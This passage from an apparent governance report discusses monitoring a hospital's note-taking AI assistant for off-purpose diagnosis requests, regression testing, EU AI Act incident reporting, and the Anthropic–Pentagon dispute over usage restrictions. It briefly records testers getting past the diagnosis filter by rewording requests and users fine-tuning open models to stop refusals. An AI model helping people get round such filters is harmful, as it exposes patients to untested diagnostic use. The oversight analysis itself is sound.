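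The hospital should have a separate alarm for diagnosis requests. Suppose the assistant handles 4,000 requests a week, of which about 40 are for diagnoses. If clinicians made these requests independently, the weekly count would rarely exceed 40 by more than about 19, which is three times the square root of 40. An alarm set at 60 requests (1.5 per cent of the total) would go off long before the count reached 320 (8 per cent). A single doctor making many requests could trigger it, so the hospital should also count how many clinicians are asking.

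Each month should be compared with the same starting month. If the share of requests asking for a diagnosis grew by a tenth every month, it would rise from 1 to 8 per cent in about 22 months, but a comparison with the previous month would never show much change. The starting month is still an imperfect standard, because the 1 per cent of requests that asked for a diagnosis were already outside the stated purpose. The hospital should investigate those without waiting for the number to rise.

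### Updates the provider doesn't announce

The assistant's output may change because of something the provider did rather than something the clinicians did. The hospital's contract can require the provider to announce changes in advance, keep the old version available for a time and restore it if the new one does worse. But the provider may not know that the model company has changed something.

Helsedirektoratet suggests validating new model versions on a fixed set of test data. The hospital can run such a set every week, even when no one has announced a new version. For example, the testers named in the strong purpose statement got past the diagnosis filter in 14 of 200 attempts, and the hospital could save those 200 requests and repeat them. A language model's answers vary, so a rise from 14 to 18 could easily be chance, but a rise to 50 would be very unlikely to be. After a rise that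 large, the hospital should ask the provider what changed and retest the assistant as it would after an announced update.

Helsedirektoratet also advises regular security tests when nothing has changed, because they can uncover new vulnerabilities or unauthorised changes.

### Reporting incidents

Suppose the assistant suggests migraine, a doctor sends the patient home, and the patient turns out to have a brain haemorrhage. Whether anyone must report this depends partly on the assistant's legal status. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 if someone died. Deployers who identify such an incident must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. For AI systems that are medical devices, injuries are still reported under medical device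 law, and the Act adds a duty to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

The assistant as sold is probably neither high-risk nor a medical device, so the provider could argue that neither set of rules requires it to report the migraine case. That argument would be weaker if the provider had known about the diagnoses and encouraged them. The hospital should report the case to the provider and to its own patient-safety office without waiting for lawyers to settle the question. The report should include the transcript, the request, the output, the component versions and what the doctor did next. The hospital should also report near misses, since a wrong list that one doctor caught may mislead another.

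Reporting helps only if somebody can act on the report. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that dividing enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office could delay intervention when AI systems act with little supervision. An assistant that filed notes overnight would be a simple example of such a system.

### Choosing a response

Once the hospital knows about the diagnosis requests, it has five main options.

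| Response | When it fits | What the hospital would do |
|---|---|---|
| Permit after validation | The use seems valuable and the hospital can test it | Run the silent trial, then add diagnosis to its own purpose statement |
| Restrict by design | The use is risky and permitted work doesn't need a free-text box | Replace the box with buttons for a shorter note and a letter |
| Train users | People misunderstand the tool and can easily catch its errors | Show clinicians cases in which the list left out a serious disease |
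| Change supplier | The need is real, but the provider can't or won't support the use | Buy a product certified for diagnosis |
| Withdraw | Serious harm is likely and no quick repair exists | Switch the assistant off and go back to typing notes |

The hospital can combine these options, for instance by removing the text box now and testing diagnosis later. Buttons are more reliable than a filter because clinicians can't get around them by rewording a request, but they also prevent harmless requests, such as moving allergies to the top of a note. Training clinicians is cheap but probably too weak alone, since those who find the lists useful will be tempted to keep asking for them. In the EU, a hospital that permits the new use may also take on a provider's legal duties.

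A common objection to strict limits is that they drive people to tools with no limits. A doctor who can't ask the assistant may type the symptoms into a public chatbot on her phone. The chatbot has no transcript of the consultation, patient data may leave the hospital, and the hospital's log doesn't include the request.

Whether the objection holds depends on how many people switch and how much riskier the other tool is. Suppose the hospital blocks 100 diagnosis requests a week, and each request is twice as risky when made to a public chatbot. If 30 requests move to the chatbot, they carry as much risk as 60 did before, so the block has reduced the risk by 40 per cent. If 60 move, the block has increased the risk by 20 per cent. The hospital can estimate how many requests move with an anonymous survey and by counting visits to chatbots from its own network, though this count will miss visits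 from personal phones.

The objection is strongest against a hospital that blocks requests and offers no alternative. It doesn't justify letting an untested use continue, because a hospital can give clinicians an approved reference tool, or a date for the trial, on the day it removes the text box.

### Who can enforce a limit

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts, as Anthropic did with the accounts it found through Clio. This monitoring can still be incomplete, since Anthropic excludes some customers from Clio's safety analysis, including trusted organisations whose contracts don't let it keep their data.

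The maker of a model with downloadable weights has much less control. The model's licence may forbid certain uses, and the maker can sue a company that openly breaks the terms. But the maker can't see what people do with their copies or take the copies back. Users can also remove a separate filter or fine-tune the model until it stops refusing requests. The maker's best chance to prevent a dangerous use is before release, when it can still leave material out of the training data or decide not to publish the weights.

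A model can also run where its maker has little control even though the weights aren't public. Since March 2025, the US Department of Defense has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could limit the department's use only by contract and could not directly see what the department did. Software recorded risk scores for prompts but could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

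### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In autumn 2025, the US Defense Department told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

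The company's chief executive gave its reasons for refusing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The government can also buy scattered records about people without a warrant, and he argued that AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life and that the law had not caught up. He accepted that military decisions belong to the department and that it could choose another supplier.

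The department saw the restrictions as a private company's veto over military operations. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, called allowing unrestricted lawful use a "simple, commonsense request" that would stop Anthropic from jeopardising critical operations and endangering troops. At the February meeting, according to an undisputed account in the court's order, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them.

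On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic called the designation legally unsound and promised to challenge it in court. The department relied on two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, which had opposite results.

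On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that the designation under one of the laws was illegal. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised. The majority noted that Anthropic had admitted building restrictions into Claude. This is compatible with the California court's finding, because a company can train a model to refuse certain tasks and still be unable to control a copy already in use. The dissenting judge, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation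 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, with the request still pending, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in a CNBC interview that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his reason, which is that the department's suppliers include weapons developers,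 who can't depend on a product whose terms forbid weapons development. The restriction he describes is broader than the two Anthropic says it insisted on.

Anthropic's bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance call for different responses. Tests could in principle show that a model had become reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and Amodei says that Anthropic offered to work with the department on reliability but the department did not accept. Tests would not resolve the objection to mass surveillance, which is that the system might do it well. The department's demand for "all lawful uses" is also too broad to test, and a model can still perform badly at a lawful use.

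The department nevertheless depended on a product whose supplier refused some of the uses it wanted, and a hospital could face the same problem. Even after the designation, the department required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Before signing a contract, a hospital should agree with its provider on which uses are permitted and how long the service will continue if either side ends the contract.
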